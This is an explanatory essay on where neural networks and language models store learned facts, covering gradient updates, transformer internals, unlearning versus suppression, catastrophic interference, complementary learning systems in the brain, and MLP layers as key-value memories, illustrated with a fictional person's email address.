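# Where in a network new knowledge lands and why it matters for unlearning

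## What does it mean for knowledge to have a place in a network?

A neural network is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers, called weights, which training sets through repeated small corrections. The large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude have billions of weights. Such a model takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and returns a probability for every possible next token. In training it picks up facts, some about private people, but it doesn't store them as a list. *Short paper* (Graßhoff, Hansen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of data-protection rights in machine learning, describes such information as implicit in the weights. Researchers still ask where a network stores a given fact, because the fact might be easier to correct, build on or remove if it occupied a small, known part of the network.

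Suppose Ilse Varga has an email address that begins with "heron48", and a model's training texts include a web page with this address. The address can't be guessed from her name, so a model that correctly completes "Ilse Varga's email address is" almost certainly learned it from that page.

### How training changes weights

During training the model predicts the next token of a text, and the training program compares the prediction with the token that actually follows. The loss, a measure of error, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right token. From the loss the program computes a gradient, which is a number for each weight: how fast the loss would rise if that weight grew a little. Then it moves every weight a small step the other way,

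new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient,

and goes on to the next batch of text.

For a matrix of weights W that turns an input x into an output Wx, each token's gradient for a weight is the product of how active the weight's input was and how strongly the loss depends on its output. A token therefore contributes no gradient to a weight whose input is zero or whose output doesn't affect the loss. Most weights meet neither condition, so training on Ilse Varga's page makes small changes to a great many weights, though some change much more than others.

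Developers do most of a model's training in pretraining, on a huge and general body of text. Fine-tuning continues the same procedure on a smaller, more specific dataset, and full fine-tuning can change every weight. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) introduced low-rank adaptation, which trains far fewer weights. It freezes a pretrained matrix W₀ and adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A. For an input x, the layer then computes W₀x + BAx, and training changes only B and A. In GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, a 12,288-by-12,288 matrix holds about 151 million weights. If B and A have a rank of 4 (their shorter dimension), they hold 98,304 weights together.

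With LoRA, whoever runs the training chooses beforehand which parts of the network can change. Hu and colleagues adapted only the attention matrices and froze the MLP layers (both explained below). The change also stays separate, so if a model learned the address through LoRA alone, subtracting BA restores the old model, without the address. Pretraining leaves no separate change to subtract. In *Effective implementation of data subjects' rights*, a report for the European Data Protection Board (EDPB, the joint body of the EU's privacy regulators), Shrishak (2025) points out that each update depends on all the updates before it. One page's contribution therefore affects everything the model learns afterwards.

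### Inside a transformer

Most language models are transformers, an architecture that Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, lay out in a survey of research on how networks compute. The model first turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, 96 in GPT-3, and each layer has an attention part and an MLP part. Neither part replaces the vector h. Each computes something from it and adds the result:

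h′ = h + Attention(h)

next h = h′ + MLP(h′)

This running vector is the residual stream. Apart from some rescaling, its final value is the original token vector plus everything the layers have added, and the model converts that sum into next-token probabilities. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, compare the stream to a communication channel. The stream does no processing itself, and whatever one layer adds stays there until another layer cancels it.

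Each layer has several attention heads, which work in parallel to move information between tokens. A head scores how relevant each token so far is to the current one, uses the scores to take a weighted mix of what the streams at those tokens contain, and adds it to the current stream. In "Ilse Varga's email address is", the model makes its prediction at the word "is". The initial vector for "is" contains nothing about Ilse Varga, so attention heads have to bring that information over from earlier tokens.

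MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers work on one token at a time. Without its constant terms, an MLP layer computes W₂σ(W₁h), where σ is a simple nonlinear function, such as one that turns negative numbers into zero. Each row of W₁ acts as a pattern and yields a high number when the stream h resembles it. That number, the activity of one neuron, scales a matching column of W₂, and the layer adds all the scaled columns to the stream. For this reason, people often describe MLP layers as key-value stores, with the rows as keys and the columns as values. For example, a row might respond to "Ilse Varga" and its matching column might push the prediction towards "heron48".

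Barez and colleagues note that a single neuron may respond strongly to several seemingly unrelated concepts. So researchers also look for facts in directions, which are particular combinations of many neurons or of many coordinates of the stream.

These quantities are either weights or activations. Weights stay fixed once training ends, while the network computes activations, the numbers in the stream and in the neurons, anew for each prompt. Learning changes the weights and recall happens in the activations, and much of the confusion about where a fact "is" comes from mixing up the two.

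### Three senses of "where"

One sense of place is the locus of the update, meaning the weights that changed when the model learned, say, Ilse Varga's address. In principle, we could find it by comparing copies of the model from just before and just after the update. In practice, nearly every weight has moved, the same batch contained other pages, and some of the movement does nothing for the address. For a fact from pretraining, the two copies seldom exist. Shrishak adds that how a particular input affects the weights of a deep network is not known, that the best methods give only estimates and take a lot of computation, and that chance in the order of the data can lead the same training text to a different model. We also can't validate one method for finding the locus by checking it against another. *LACUNA* (Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues, 2026) calls that circular, since it measures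 only whether the two methods agree.

A separate question is which parts of the network produce the answer during recall. Causal tracing is a standard way to find these recall sites. The researcher adds random noise to the name in the prompt so that the model no longer outputs the address, then repeats the noisy run but copies in a few activations from a clean one, say those of the MLP layers around layer 10 at the last token of the name. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) defines the tracing effect as the resulting rise in the probability of the right answer. This is a stricter test than training a separate classifier to read the address off the activations, because a classifier can find information at a point where the model doesn't use it.

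An engineer may only want to know where a change to the weights would alter the answer. We call these places intervention sites. Knowledge editing, which rewrites single facts through targeted changes to the weights, depends on finding them.

There is some reason to expect the three to overlap. The gradient is largest for weights with active inputs and strong effects on the prediction, so learning tends to change the pathways that were in use at the time. But it is easy to construct cases where they part:

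- A head that carries information from any name to the end of any question was there before the model saw the page. Recall of the address depends on it, yet it holds nothing about Ilse Varga, and disabling it would damage thousands of other facts.
- Suppose the model absorbed the address in pretraining but could not produce it in reply to a question. Fine-tuning on unrelated questions and answers might make it available. The most recent change would then lie in whatever links a question to its answer, and the address itself somewhere else.
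- Suppose layer 10 raises the score for "heron48" by 6 points. An edit to layer 20 that lowers the score by 8 makes the address disappear from the output and leaves layer 10 exactly as it was.

The last case follows from the residual stream being a sum. Hase and colleagues suggest a similar hypothesis: "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." But they note that swapping a transformer's layers around badly damages it, so where information enters the stream should matter. Either way, they conclude that causal tracing and editing answer different questions, and that success at one need not confirm a claim about the other. Barez and colleagues likewise warn that finding a mechanism, even with causal evidence, does not guarantee control over the behaviour. One reason they give is the "hydra effect", in which other components make up for one that a researcher has knocked out.

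*From Parameters to Answers* (2026) draws a related distinction between where knowledge resides and how a query reaches it in an ordinary run of the model. A claim like "the address is in layer 10" therefore means little without the evidence for it. A successful edit to layer 10 shows that the layer is special only if the same edit has been tried in layers 5 and 20 and worked less well there.

### Unlearning, suppression and erasure

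Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, give the strict definition of unlearning. They divide the training data into a forget set, whose influence should be removed, and a retain set, which is everything else. Unlearning is exact if the models a procedure produces have the same probability distribution as models trained from scratch on the retain set alone. The definition compares distributions because training involves chance, so there is no single right model to match. An approximate version allows a small distance between the two distributions, measured either in the weights or in behaviour.

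This definition is about data and only indirectly about knowledge. If the address also appeared on a second page outside the forget set, a retrained model might well learn it from there. Exact unlearning would then leave the address in the model, which probably wouldn't satisfy Ilse Varga.

Much of the work on language models uses "unlearning" more loosely, for any change that makes a trained model lose specified knowledge and keep the rest. The forget set is then typically a list of prompts with answers the model should lose, and the retain set a list of prompts with answers it should keep. *SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025) describes a common recipe that minimizes the sum of two losses, one that pushes the model away from the forget set and a weighted one that holds its behaviour steady on the retain set. According to Boglioni and colleagues, unlearning should remove the answer even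 when the question is reworded, preserve other abilities, and take less compute than retraining.

Yoon and colleagues object to the loose usage. A model that refuses every question about Ilse Varga gets a perfect unlearning score on a test that only counts correct addresses, while a model that never saw her page would probably guess a plausible but wrong address. Their objection is a sound warning about evidence, but it sets a standard that is hard to meet, because nobody can retrain a large model often enough to know the distribution the definition refers to.

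The looser usage requires a distinction between suppression and erasure. Suppressed knowledge no longer shows in the model's outputs but remains in the weights. Erased knowledge is gone from the weights, so even someone with full access to them could recover it no more easily than from a model that never had it. The edit to layer 20 above is a case of suppression, because undoing the edit or training it away brings "heron48" back. A filter that blocks the address before it reaches the user doesn't change the weights at all. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) adds a level between suppression and erasure, where the knowledge is weaker inside the model but still present.

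### Who wants removal

The clearest demand for unlearning comes from privacy law. Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to have their personal data erased in certain cases, and the EDPB's *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026) lists this among the data-protection rights people exercise most often. Shrishak interprets the right as covering both the training data and their influence on the model. In an opinion on when a model counts as anonymous, the EDPB (2024) warned that personal data may remain "absorbed" in the model's parameters.

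The extent of the duty to erase personal data is unsettled. Graßhoff and colleagues report that retraining from scratch is widely seen as the most compliant response. Some legal scholars hold that a person can demand it, but the French regulator accepts that its cost may justify a refusal. *Erasing personal data in an AI era*, an article on the Leiden Law Blog, doubts that approximate unlearning would count as complete and permanent erasure, and notes that AI companies seem to have settled for filtering outputs.

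Copyright is a second source of pressure. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft for training on its articles, and a successful claim could raise the question of what developers must remove from a model. Developers also have their own reasons to remove hazardous knowledge, such as knowledge that helps with biological or chemical weapons or with cyberattacks.

Ren and colleagues suggest that legal compliance may require removing knowledge, while suppression may be enough for harmful knowledge. Suppression seems too weak a standard for models whose weights are public. Anyone can download such a model and train it further, so suppression offers no protection if a little training undoes it.

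### What might depend on place

Where a network stores a fact could affect three outcomes. The first is whether the model can use the fact beyond reciting it. A model that completes the sentence about Ilse Varga may or may not correctly answer whose address begins with "heron48", or whether her address contains the name of a bird. The second is removability, meaning whether her address can be permanently removed while her neighbour's stays. The third is persistence, meaning whether the address survives later training on other material. Such training changes the weights that hold the address and, in the extreme case, called catastrophic interference, erases what they stored.

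## Why does new learning overwrite old knowledge, and how might a brain avoid it?

In the late 1980s the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen taught a small neural network to add. They trained it on the seventeen sums that contain a 1 (1+1 through 9+1, and 1+2 through 1+9) until it made no mistakes, and then on the seventeen sums that contain a 2. Its accuracy on the old sums fell to 57% after one pass through the new ones and 30% after two, according to *Is There "Catastrophic Interference" in Connectionist Networks?* (Hetherington and Seidenberg, 1989), which repeated the experiment. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999), a review of the following decade's research, reports that accuracy fell to 20% within five passes, 1% after another five, and zero by the fifteenth. McCloskey and Cohen called this catastrophic interference.

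People forget far less than neural networks do when they learn something new. In a 1959 experiment by Barnes and Underwood, volunteers learned to answer nonsense syllables with adjectives (such as "dax" with "regal") and then learned a new adjective for each syllable. *Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex* (McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly, 1995) compares their results with those of a network that McCloskey and Cohen trained on a similar task. The volunteers could still recall more than half of the first list once they had fully learned the second, whereas the network lost almost the whole first list before it got a single item of the second right.

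Ratcliff (1990), in *Connectionist models of recognition memory*, found the same rapid loss in networks trained on items one after another and then tested on recognising them. He also found that, as learning went on, the networks did not get steadily better at distinguishing studied items from new ones, and sometimes got worse.

A wrong answer doesn't prove that the weights have lost the sum. Hetherington and Seidenberg trained their copy of the network on the ones, then on the twos, and then on a mixture of the ones and some new sums with a 3. Accuracy on the ones rose from 12.5% to 86.3% in three passes and to 97.5% in five. Most of that jump may only show that a network that can already add learns more addition quickly, because the network did about as well on the new threes in those five passes. The better evidence that some of the old learning survived is that over the first 25 passes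 the network made significantly fewer errors on the ones than on the threes, although the two sets were equally hard for a fresh network. French adds that later studies found cases of deeper forgetting.

### One step of training, two answers

A network with a single output and no hidden layer is enough to show the cause. Its answer to an input x is the dot product w · x: multiply each number in the input by its weight and add up the results. Let t be the right answer to a new item, and e = t − w · x_new the network's error on it. If the loss is half the squared error, the gradient is −e x_new, and one training step with learning rate η gives

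w′ = w + η e x_new.

Now put an old item through the changed network:

w′ · x_old = w · x_old + η e (x_new · x_old).

The answer to the old item has changed by the product of the learning rate, the error on the new item, and the dot product of the two inputs. If all inputs are scaled to length 1 and contain no negative numbers, this dot product, which we can call the overlap, ranges from 0 for inputs with no active units in common to 1 for identical inputs.

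Suppose the output is a score for "heron48", and the network correctly gives 1 for Ilse Varga. A new page lists a different address for a woman called Ilse Vargha. The network also gives 1 for her when it should give 0, so the error is −1. With a learning rate of 0.5, one step lowers Vargha's score by 0.5. The same step also changes Varga's score, by an amount that depends on how much the network's codes for the two names overlap. If the overlap is 0.8, her score changes by 0.5 × (−1) × 0.8 = −0.4 and falls to 0.6. If the overlap is 0.1, it changes by −0.05 and falls to 0.95.

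Each further training step halves the remaining error on Vargha. By the time her score reaches 0, Varga's has dropped by 0.8 in one case and 0.1 in the other. A smaller learning rate would take more steps to reach the same scores, so learning slowly doesn't by itself protect old knowledge when the network trains only on the new item.

Retraining the old item helps. With an overlap of 0.8, Varga's score is now 0.2. Retraining it to 1 raises Vargha's to 0.64, and retraining Vargha's to 0 then lowers Varga's by 0.51. Each full round leaves 64% of the previous error, so after ten rounds the error is about 0.01. With an overlap of 0.1, one round is enough. Alternating like this is the simplest form of interleaving. It finds weights that give both correct answers even when the codes are very similar, but it takes longer the more similar they are.

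McCloskey and Cohen's network was close to the bad case. It coded each digit with three neighbouring units out of twelve, so 1 and 2 had two units in common, and it used one more unit for the plus sign. The inputs for 1+3 and 2+3 therefore shared six of their seven active units, an overlap of about 0.86, but had different correct answers.

### The price of separate storage

The same term also produces generalization. Suppose a network gives 0 for both "a sparrow can fly" and "a robin can fly", and is then trained on the sparrow until it gives 1. Without any training on robins, the robin's score rises to 0.8 if the codes for the two birds have an overlap of 0.8, and to 0.1 if the overlap is 0.1. This side effect is called interference rather than generalization when the old item's answer should have stayed the same.

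This limits attempts to prevent forgetting by separating the codes for different items. Murre (1992), in *The Effects of Pattern Presentation on Interference in Backpropagation Networks*, reviewed six proposed remedies and concluded that they all reduce or work around overlap in the hidden layer, the units between input and output. French's method, activation sharpening, slightly raises the activity of the most active hidden units for each item and lowers the rest, so that over training each item comes to use only a few units. This reduced forgetting considerably, provided the network didn't have to learn too many items. But French reports that networks with such sparse codes are worse at generalizing to new examples and at telling items apart.

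One model he describes, ALCOVE, shows the trade-off clearly. Each of its hidden units responds only to inputs within a certain distance. When that distance is small, learning one item hardly disturbs the others, and the network is close to a list of examples. As the distance grows, the network generalizes more but also forgets more.

Other remedies leave the codes for old and new items overlapping and change what the network trains on. Rehearsal mixes some old items in with the new ones. If nobody kept the old items, a method Anthony Robins published in 1995 can generate substitutes. It feeds random inputs to the trained network, records the outputs, and uses these input-output pairs in place of the old items. The pairs approximately record what the network computed before it trained on the new items, though real old items work better.

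Pretraining can also help. McRae and Hetherington found in 1993 that catastrophic interference disappeared when they first trained a network on a random sample from a highly regular domain. According to French, a new item from such a domain resembles what the network has already learned, so learning it disturbs little. In the equation, the overlap is high but the error is small. A language model has had an enormous amount of pretraining, so it may not forget the way a network with fifty hidden units does.

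### A fast learner and a slow one

McClelland and colleagues thought that interference might explain why mammals seem to have two memory systems. The theory of complementary learning systems (CLS) holds that mammals need two because no single code can do the work of both. One system centres on the hippocampus, a small structure deep in the temporal lobe. The other is the neocortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain, which supports perception, language and general knowledge.

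On this theory, the hippocampus learns single events quickly and keeps them apart. Its codes are sparse, meaning that few neurons are active at once, and each neuron responds to a particular combination of features. *What Learning Systems do Intelligent Agents Need?*, a 2016 update of the theory by Kumaran, Hassabis and McClelland, gives 1% of neurons active as an example of a sparse code and 20% as a dense one. If the active neurons were chosen at random, two events would share about 1% of their active neurons under the first code and 20% under the second. Real events resemble one another, so their codes would overlap more than that. However, one part of the hippocampus, the dentate gyrus, appears to give even similar events distinct patterns. Another part, CA3, can restore a whole pattern from a fragment. Connections back to the neocortex then revive the activity that accompanied the original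 event.

The neocortex uses denser codes, represents similar things with similar codes, and changes only a little with each experience. McClelland and colleagues give two reasons why it has to learn slowly. First, each experience is a single sample from the world, and a high learning rate keeps refitting the weights to the latest sample, while small steps average over many. Second, the best change to one weight depends on all the others, so after a large step, the gradient it was based on no longer holds.

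New events reach the neocortex by replay. During rest and sleep, the hippocampus reactivates recent patterns, and each reactivation adjusts the neocortex slightly. Because these adjustments come between other experiences, the neocortex receives interleaved training. The evidence for replay itself is good. Wilson and McNaughton recorded 50 to 100 hippocampal neurons at a time in rats and found that neurons that fired together while a rat explored also fired together in its sleep afterwards, but not in its sleep beforehand. In 1995 there was little direct evidence that this activity reached the neocortex and changed it. Kumaran and colleagues later cited an experiment in which blocking the output of CA3 in mice, after they had learned to fear a place, impaired consolidation.

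### The penguin

McClelland and colleagues reran a simulation by David Rumelhart to show what the neocortex gains from slow learning. The network receives a thing and a relation, such as "robin" and "can", and has to activate all the correct completions, in this case "grow", "move" and "fly". The training set contained true statements about two trees, two flowers, two birds and two fish, and about the groups they belong to. The network went through the set 500 times, making small changes to its connections.

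After 25 passes, the network's internal codes made no sense, and the oak's code was closest to the canary's. After 200, it had separated plants from animals, and after 500, each tree, flower, bird and fish had its own kind as its nearest neighbour. The inputs didn't mark these groups, which arose because similar things needed similar answers. The researchers then added a sparrow and trained the network only on which groups it belongs to, mixing this in with the rest of the training. The sparrow got a code close to those of the robin and the canary, and the network correctly answered questions about sparrows that it had never trained on.

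The network then had to learn about the penguin, a bird that swims and can't fly. Focused training showed it only the new penguin facts, repeatedly, while interleaved training mixed them with everything else at the same learning rate. The network learned the penguin much faster with focused training, but it also began to attribute the penguin's abilities to the other animals and, to a lesser extent, the plants. Its answers about birds worsened most, while its answers about fish improved slightly because fish do swim and don't fly. The interference term predicts this pattern, because the penguin's code overlaps heavily with the robin's and the errors on "fly" and "swim" push the robin's answers the wrong way.

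Interleaved training took far longer and did almost no damage. The network eventually gave the right answers for penguins while robins went on flying.

The hippocampus could not do all this by itself. Kumaran and colleagues point out that its capacity is limited and that separated codes don't capture what two events have in common.

### What a lesion removes

The main evidence for the theory comes from brain damage. In 1957 Scoville and Milner described HM, a patient whose surgery had removed large parts of the hippocampal system on both sides of the brain. Afterwards he had profound difficulty remembering new events, and he had also lost much of his memory of the weeks and months before the operation. His intellect and his older memories seemed intact. Later studies of patients with such damage also found that recent memories were more impaired than older ones, and in some severe cases the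 impairment stretched back 15 years or more.

Patients differ in what they knew and how well they had learned it. Animal experiments can fix both and vary only the delay between learning and surgery:

- Winocur (1990) let rats meet another rat that had eaten a particular food, which makes them prefer that food later.
- Kim and Fanselow (1992) gave rats electric shocks in a box and measured how much they froze in fear when they returned to it.
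- Zola-Morgan and Squire (1990) taught monkeys which object in each of 20 pairs earned a reward.

In both studies of rats, those lesioned within a day of learning performed at chance, and those lesioned later did much better. The monkeys did badly on what they had learned two or four weeks before surgery, but not on older material.

McClelland and colleagues emphasize that in these results, the animals remembered older material *better* than recent material after a lesion. Something outside the hippocampus must therefore have grown stronger between learning and the lesion. If the brain had simply stored every memory twice from the start, in a hippocampal copy that fades quickly and a neocortical copy that fades slowly, a lesion would matter less for older memories because there would be less of the hippocampal copy to lose. But the neocortical copy would also have faded a little, so lesioned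 animals would never do better after a longer delay.

The effect depends on what the animal learned as well as when. The rats that lost their fear of the box kept their fear of a tone that had come with the shock. That simpler association doesn't seem to need the hippocampus, however old the memory is.

The human data are messier, and there was some dispute over the gradient in humans. One study tested patients' memory of single-season television shows before and after electroconvulsive treatment and found the same pattern. But the patients had been depressed, which may have affected how well they remembered recent shows in the first place, and the treatment may have affected more than the hippocampus.

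These experiments suggest that removing a memory depends on both where it is stored and how old it is. The same operation wipes out a day-old memory but spares a month-old one. The day-old memory depends on connections that surgery can take out while leaving general knowledge alone. The month-old memory depends on small changes across neocortical connections that also serve thousands of other memories, so cutting those out would do much wider damage. It would therefore be better to remove a fact such as Ilse Varga's address from a brain soon after it was learned.

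Even an early hippocampal lesion might not remove a memory completely. In the theory, nothing directs a memory to one system or the other, so the neocortex also learns slightly from the original experience. *A complementary systems account of word learning* (Davis and Gaskell, 2009) describes two patients with almost no hippocampus left who appeared, on ordinary tests, to know no facts or faces from after their injury. They did better, though still well below healthy people, when the test let them rely on a feeling of familiarity, for example by picking a famous face out of a group of strangers. A lesion also removes everything recent at once, so these experiments don't show how to remove a single memory and keep others from the same week.

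Davis and Gaskell's work on word learning suggests that consolidation affects how knowledge is used as well as how easily it can be removed. People can learn a new spoken word in minutes, but it doesn't begin to compete with similar-sounding words during speech recognition, as familiar words do, until they have consolidated it, typically overnight. Brain imaging fits this account, since hippocampal responses change during initial learning, while responses in the neocortex become word-like only after a night has passed.

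The theory also predicts which details won't last. Hippocampal traces decay, so a new detail lasts only if replay establishes it in the neocortex first. The neocortex easily absorbs what an event has in common with many others, and may already hold it. Arbitrary details take longer and are often lost. An email address is mostly arbitrary detail, so under this theory it would reach the neocortex only through frequent replay.

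### When the neocortex learns fast

In 2007 Tse and colleagues reported results that didn't fit this timetable. They trained rats in an arena where each of six flavours of food was buried in a different place. A rat tasted one flavour in a start box and could then dig up more of it at the matching place. The rats took many sessions to learn the six pairs. The researchers then replaced two of the pairs with new ones for a single session, and the next day the rats searched in the right new places. A day later the researchers destroyed the hippocampus in some of the rats. After recovery, these rats still remembered both the old pairs and the new ones, but they could not learn any more.

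These memories became independent of the hippocampus within 48 hours, whereas other rat studies had suggested that this takes weeks. Even healthy rats showed no measurable learning after one exposure to two new pairs in an unfamiliar arena, so the effect depended on what the rats already knew. Psychologists call this kind of organized earlier knowledge a schema.

McClelland (2013), in *Incorporating Rapid Neocortical Learning of New Schema-Consistent Information Into Complementary Learning Systems*, replied with the same Rumelhart network. He conceded that the 1995 paper had not sufficiently emphasized that the penguin contradicted what the network knew about birds. This time he also added a trout that does what other fish do and a cardinal that does what other birds do. With focused training and unchanged settings, the network learned either of them very quickly and with little harm to its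 existing knowledge. Learning the penguin again took many more presentations and damaged that knowledge considerably.

The interference term again helps explain the difference. The network already has a code that produces all the right answers for a fish. It only has to connect the new "trout" input to that code, and no other item uses the connections from that input. Once those connections are in place, the error is close to zero, so the other weights change little. In a second simulation, McClelland found that consistent new items produced large changes in the connections needed to add them to the schema, and inconsistent ones did not. He intended this to parallel another experiment by Tse and colleagues, in which two new pairs in a familiar arena switched on more plasticity-related genes in the rats' neocortex than six new pairs in an unfamiliar one.

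This is a fair defence of the theory, but the trout is an easy case because everything the network had to learn about it followed from its being a fish. The rats had to learn which flavour went with which place, and they couldn't have guessed this from any amount of experience with the arena. McClelland notes that both tasks have an arbitrary element, but in the network it amounts to assigning one input to one existing group. Ilse Varga's address falls somewhere between the trout and the penguin. It fits everything a model has learned about the form of email addresses, but the model can learn "heron48" only from the page.

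In most experiments on people, a schema speeds up learning. In *Motor cortical areas facilitate schema-mediated integration of new motor information into memory*, Reverberi, Dolfen and colleagues (2026) taught 60 volunteers an eight-key finger sequence and, a day later, a changed version of it. Half the volunteers learned a version that kept 75% of the keys in their old positions, and they performed better than the other half, whose version kept only 12.5%. Brain scans of the 75% group showed specific involvement of the left primary motor cortex, and weaker coupling between the motor cortex on both sides and a set of regions that included the hippocampus. This is consistent with learning that relies less on the hippocampus, although scans can't establish that the memory was stored in the motor cortex.

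The 2016 update allows the neocortex to learn quickly when new material fits existing knowledge. It also no longer requires replay to match the statistics of experience. Reward and novelty can make some events replay more often than they occurred, so one encounter with a lion at a watering hole may influence learning more than many uneventful visits. The update also gives the hippocampus some ability to generalize. If someone has seen A with B, and B with C, recalling one pair can reactivate the other and reveal the link between A and C. The two systems still encode information differently, but the theory separates their roles less strictly than it did in 1995.

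### A rival account of old memories

Lynn Nadel and Morris Moscovitch proposed the best-known rival, multiple trace theory, in 1997. In this theory, the hippocampus lays down another trace each time a person recalls an event. Older memories have been recalled more often, so they have more traces, spread over more of the hippocampus, and partial damage is likely to leave some of them intact. That would produce the same gradient without memories moving to the neocortex. Detailed memories of events always depend on the hippocampus in this theory, although facts and the gist of events become independent of it.

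The two theories are hard to tell apart by partial lesions. McClelland and colleagues note that amnesia reaches further back in patients with more extensive damage, which fits both theories. The clearest test is whether someone with no hippocampus left can recall an old event in detail. Kumaran and colleagues acknowledge some evidence that the details of an event can depend on the hippocampal region for as long as they last, so the gap between the theories has narrowed. The remaining difference matters for removal because, if multiple trace theory is right, destroying the whole hippocampus would take away the details of a thirty-year-old event and leave only its gist.

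Consolidation may also leave a memory in two places for a time. Remme, Bergmann and colleagues (2021), in *Hebbian plasticity in parallel synaptic pathways*, modelled a cell that receives the same cue by a direct path and a slower, indirect one. At first only the indirect path can make the cell fire. The direct signal arrives a few milliseconds earlier, and a common rule of synaptic change strengthens connections that are active just before a cell fires, so the direct path gradually learns to produce the response by itself. Its weights move towards the best linear approximation of what the indirect path computes, which is one reason a memory might change as it consolidates. The indirect path keeps the original memory until newer ones overwrite it. Before that happens, removing the memory would mean dealing with both copies, which may differ.

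### Which layers forget

The networks in these older simulations had one or two hidden layers. In a network with many layers, some could cause more of the forgetting than others. Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu (2020), in *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting*, looked for the layers responsible in three kinds of deep image classifier. They trained each network to sort photographs into five classes, such as airplanes and cats, and then trained it on five other classes.

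Comparing each layer's activations before and after the second task showed that the layers near the input had barely changed, while those near the output had changed a great deal. Freezing the lowest layers during the second task hardly affected how well the network learned it. After the second task, resetting the highest layers to their earlier weights restored much of the accuracy on the first task, while resetting the lowest layers restored far less. The resets are the strongest evidence of the three, since a layer could change a lot without causing any forgetting.

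Two common remedies, replaying stored examples and elastic weight consolidation, worked mainly by keeping the higher layers stable. Elastic weight consolidation penalizes changes to each weight in proportion to how strongly the old task's answers depend on it. Stability isn't strictly necessary, since Ramasesh and colleagues also describe a method that makes the weight changes orthogonal (non-overlapping) and tolerates arbitrarily large changes in the higher layers. Across about a tenfold range in the number of weights, wider networks learned both tasks better but forgot roughly as much.

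They derive the interference term for a deep network by assuming that only the final layer keeps learning after the first task. The activations entering this layer then replace the inputs in the equation, and the effects of all the new examples add up. When every layer learns, a similar formula holds for small steps. In each layer, the interference between two items is proportional to the overlap between their input activations times the overlap in how the layer's outputs affect their answers. Two facts with almost the same input to a layer can therefore avoid interference there if the layer's outputs affect their answers differently.

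The equation also explains why forgetting was worst when the two tasks were moderately similar. Tasks with nothing in common have zero overlap, and identical tasks produce zero error because the network already knows the answers, so neither case causes forgetting. Ramasesh and colleagues confirmed this by blending the images and labels of the first task with those of a dissimilar one in varying proportions, and forgetting peaked at intermediate blends. For the address in our example, a second copy of Ilse Varga's page should do no harm and a page about plumbing very little, while a page about Ilse Vargha should do the most.

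How similar two tasks are to a network depends on its earlier training. A network that had only learned to tell some objects apart forgot less when its next task was about other objects than when it was about animals. When the first task included both animals and objects, the result reversed, and a second task about objects caused more forgetting of the object classes than of the animal classes. Ramasesh and colleagues attribute this to the first network's training, which had not required it to represent animals differently from objects. Adding an "other" category of assorted images to the first task made a network represent unfamiliar things separately, which could reduce later forgetting.

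These networks were image classifiers, and learning five new classes differs from learning one new fact. One of the three designs, ResNet, adds each block's output to a running sum, as a transformer does, and it showed the same pattern. This makes the result somewhat more likely to carry over to language models, but it doesn't establish that facts in a transformer are most at risk near the output.

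### A transformer has no hippocampus

A standard transformer has no separate fast store in its weights, so in CLS theory it corresponds to the neocortex without a hippocampus. Training updates all the weights by the same procedure, and no part of the network stores recent examples to replay later.

In pretraining, the stored dataset plays the role of the hippocampus. Developers shuffle the texts and feed them to the model in mixed order, so its training is interleaved from the start. Fine-tuning on a batch of new facts alone is closer to the focused training in the penguin example. A later section covers how much language models forget when they learn facts in sequence. Deleting a page from the dataset after the model has trained on it resembles a late hippocampal lesion, because it prevents further replay but leaves whatever the weights have already absorbed.

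The prompt is a kind of fast store. If a user pastes in Ilse Varga's page, the model can immediately answer questions about her address without damaging its other knowledge. But this memory consists of activations, so it is lost when the conversation ends, and none of it enters the weights unless someone later trains on the conversation.

Engineers can also add a memory store to a network. Kumaran and colleagues discuss networks with memory modules that resemble the hippocampus in some respects. A LoRA module has one of the hippocampus's useful properties, since whoever trained it can remove it. By default, it lacks the others, because its codes needn't be sparse, so two facts in the same module can interfere, and it replays nothing into the main weights. If a developer merges the module into the main weights and continues training, its knowledge soon can't be removed cleanly, much like a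 consolidated memory. Researchers have also tried training networks from the start to keep chosen material separate, which a later section covers.

We therefore can't use the lesion experiments to decide where to cut in a transformer, but the interference term does apply there, and it doesn't require two separate organs. The codes for two facts may overlap heavily in one layer and hardly at all in another.

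## Which parts of a language model hold a newly learned fact?

Ilse Varga's address could be stored in a model's attention heads, in its MLP layers, or spread across both. The MLP layers contain about two-thirds of a typical transformer's weights, and much of the research on where models store facts began with them.

### MLP layers as a memory

In the key-value description of MLP layers, keys detect patterns and values feed the prediction. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) tested this description in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, using a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles. They sampled ten of the 4,096 neurons in each layer, 160 in all. For each neuron, they ran every opening fragment of every training sentence ("I", "I love", "I love dogs") through the model and kept the 25 fragments that activated the neuron most.

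Graduate students then looked for patterns that at least three of the 25 fragments shared. They found at least one for every neuron, and 65% to 80% of the fragments fitted a pattern. In layers 1 to 9, most patterns were superficial. For example, one neuron in layer 1 responded to fragments ending in "substitutes". From layer 10 up, more of the patterns concerned meaning, and one neuron in layer 16 responded to text about television shows.

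The evidence for the values is weaker. Geva and colleagues converted each value into a ranking of next tokens, as if it were the final state of the stream. They checked whether the top token was the word that actually followed the fragment that activated the neuron most strongly. In the lower ten layers this almost never happened. Above them the rate rose to 3.5%, which is thousands of times better than chance, but there was still no match for the great majority of neurons. The lower layers may represent information differently from the output, in which case this conversion can't reveal what their values do.

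A layer's output also usually combines many neurons. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of a layer's neurons, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top token was not the top token of any single neuron. If "heron48" is stored in an MLP layer, it is therefore probably a sum of many values that also serve other purposes.

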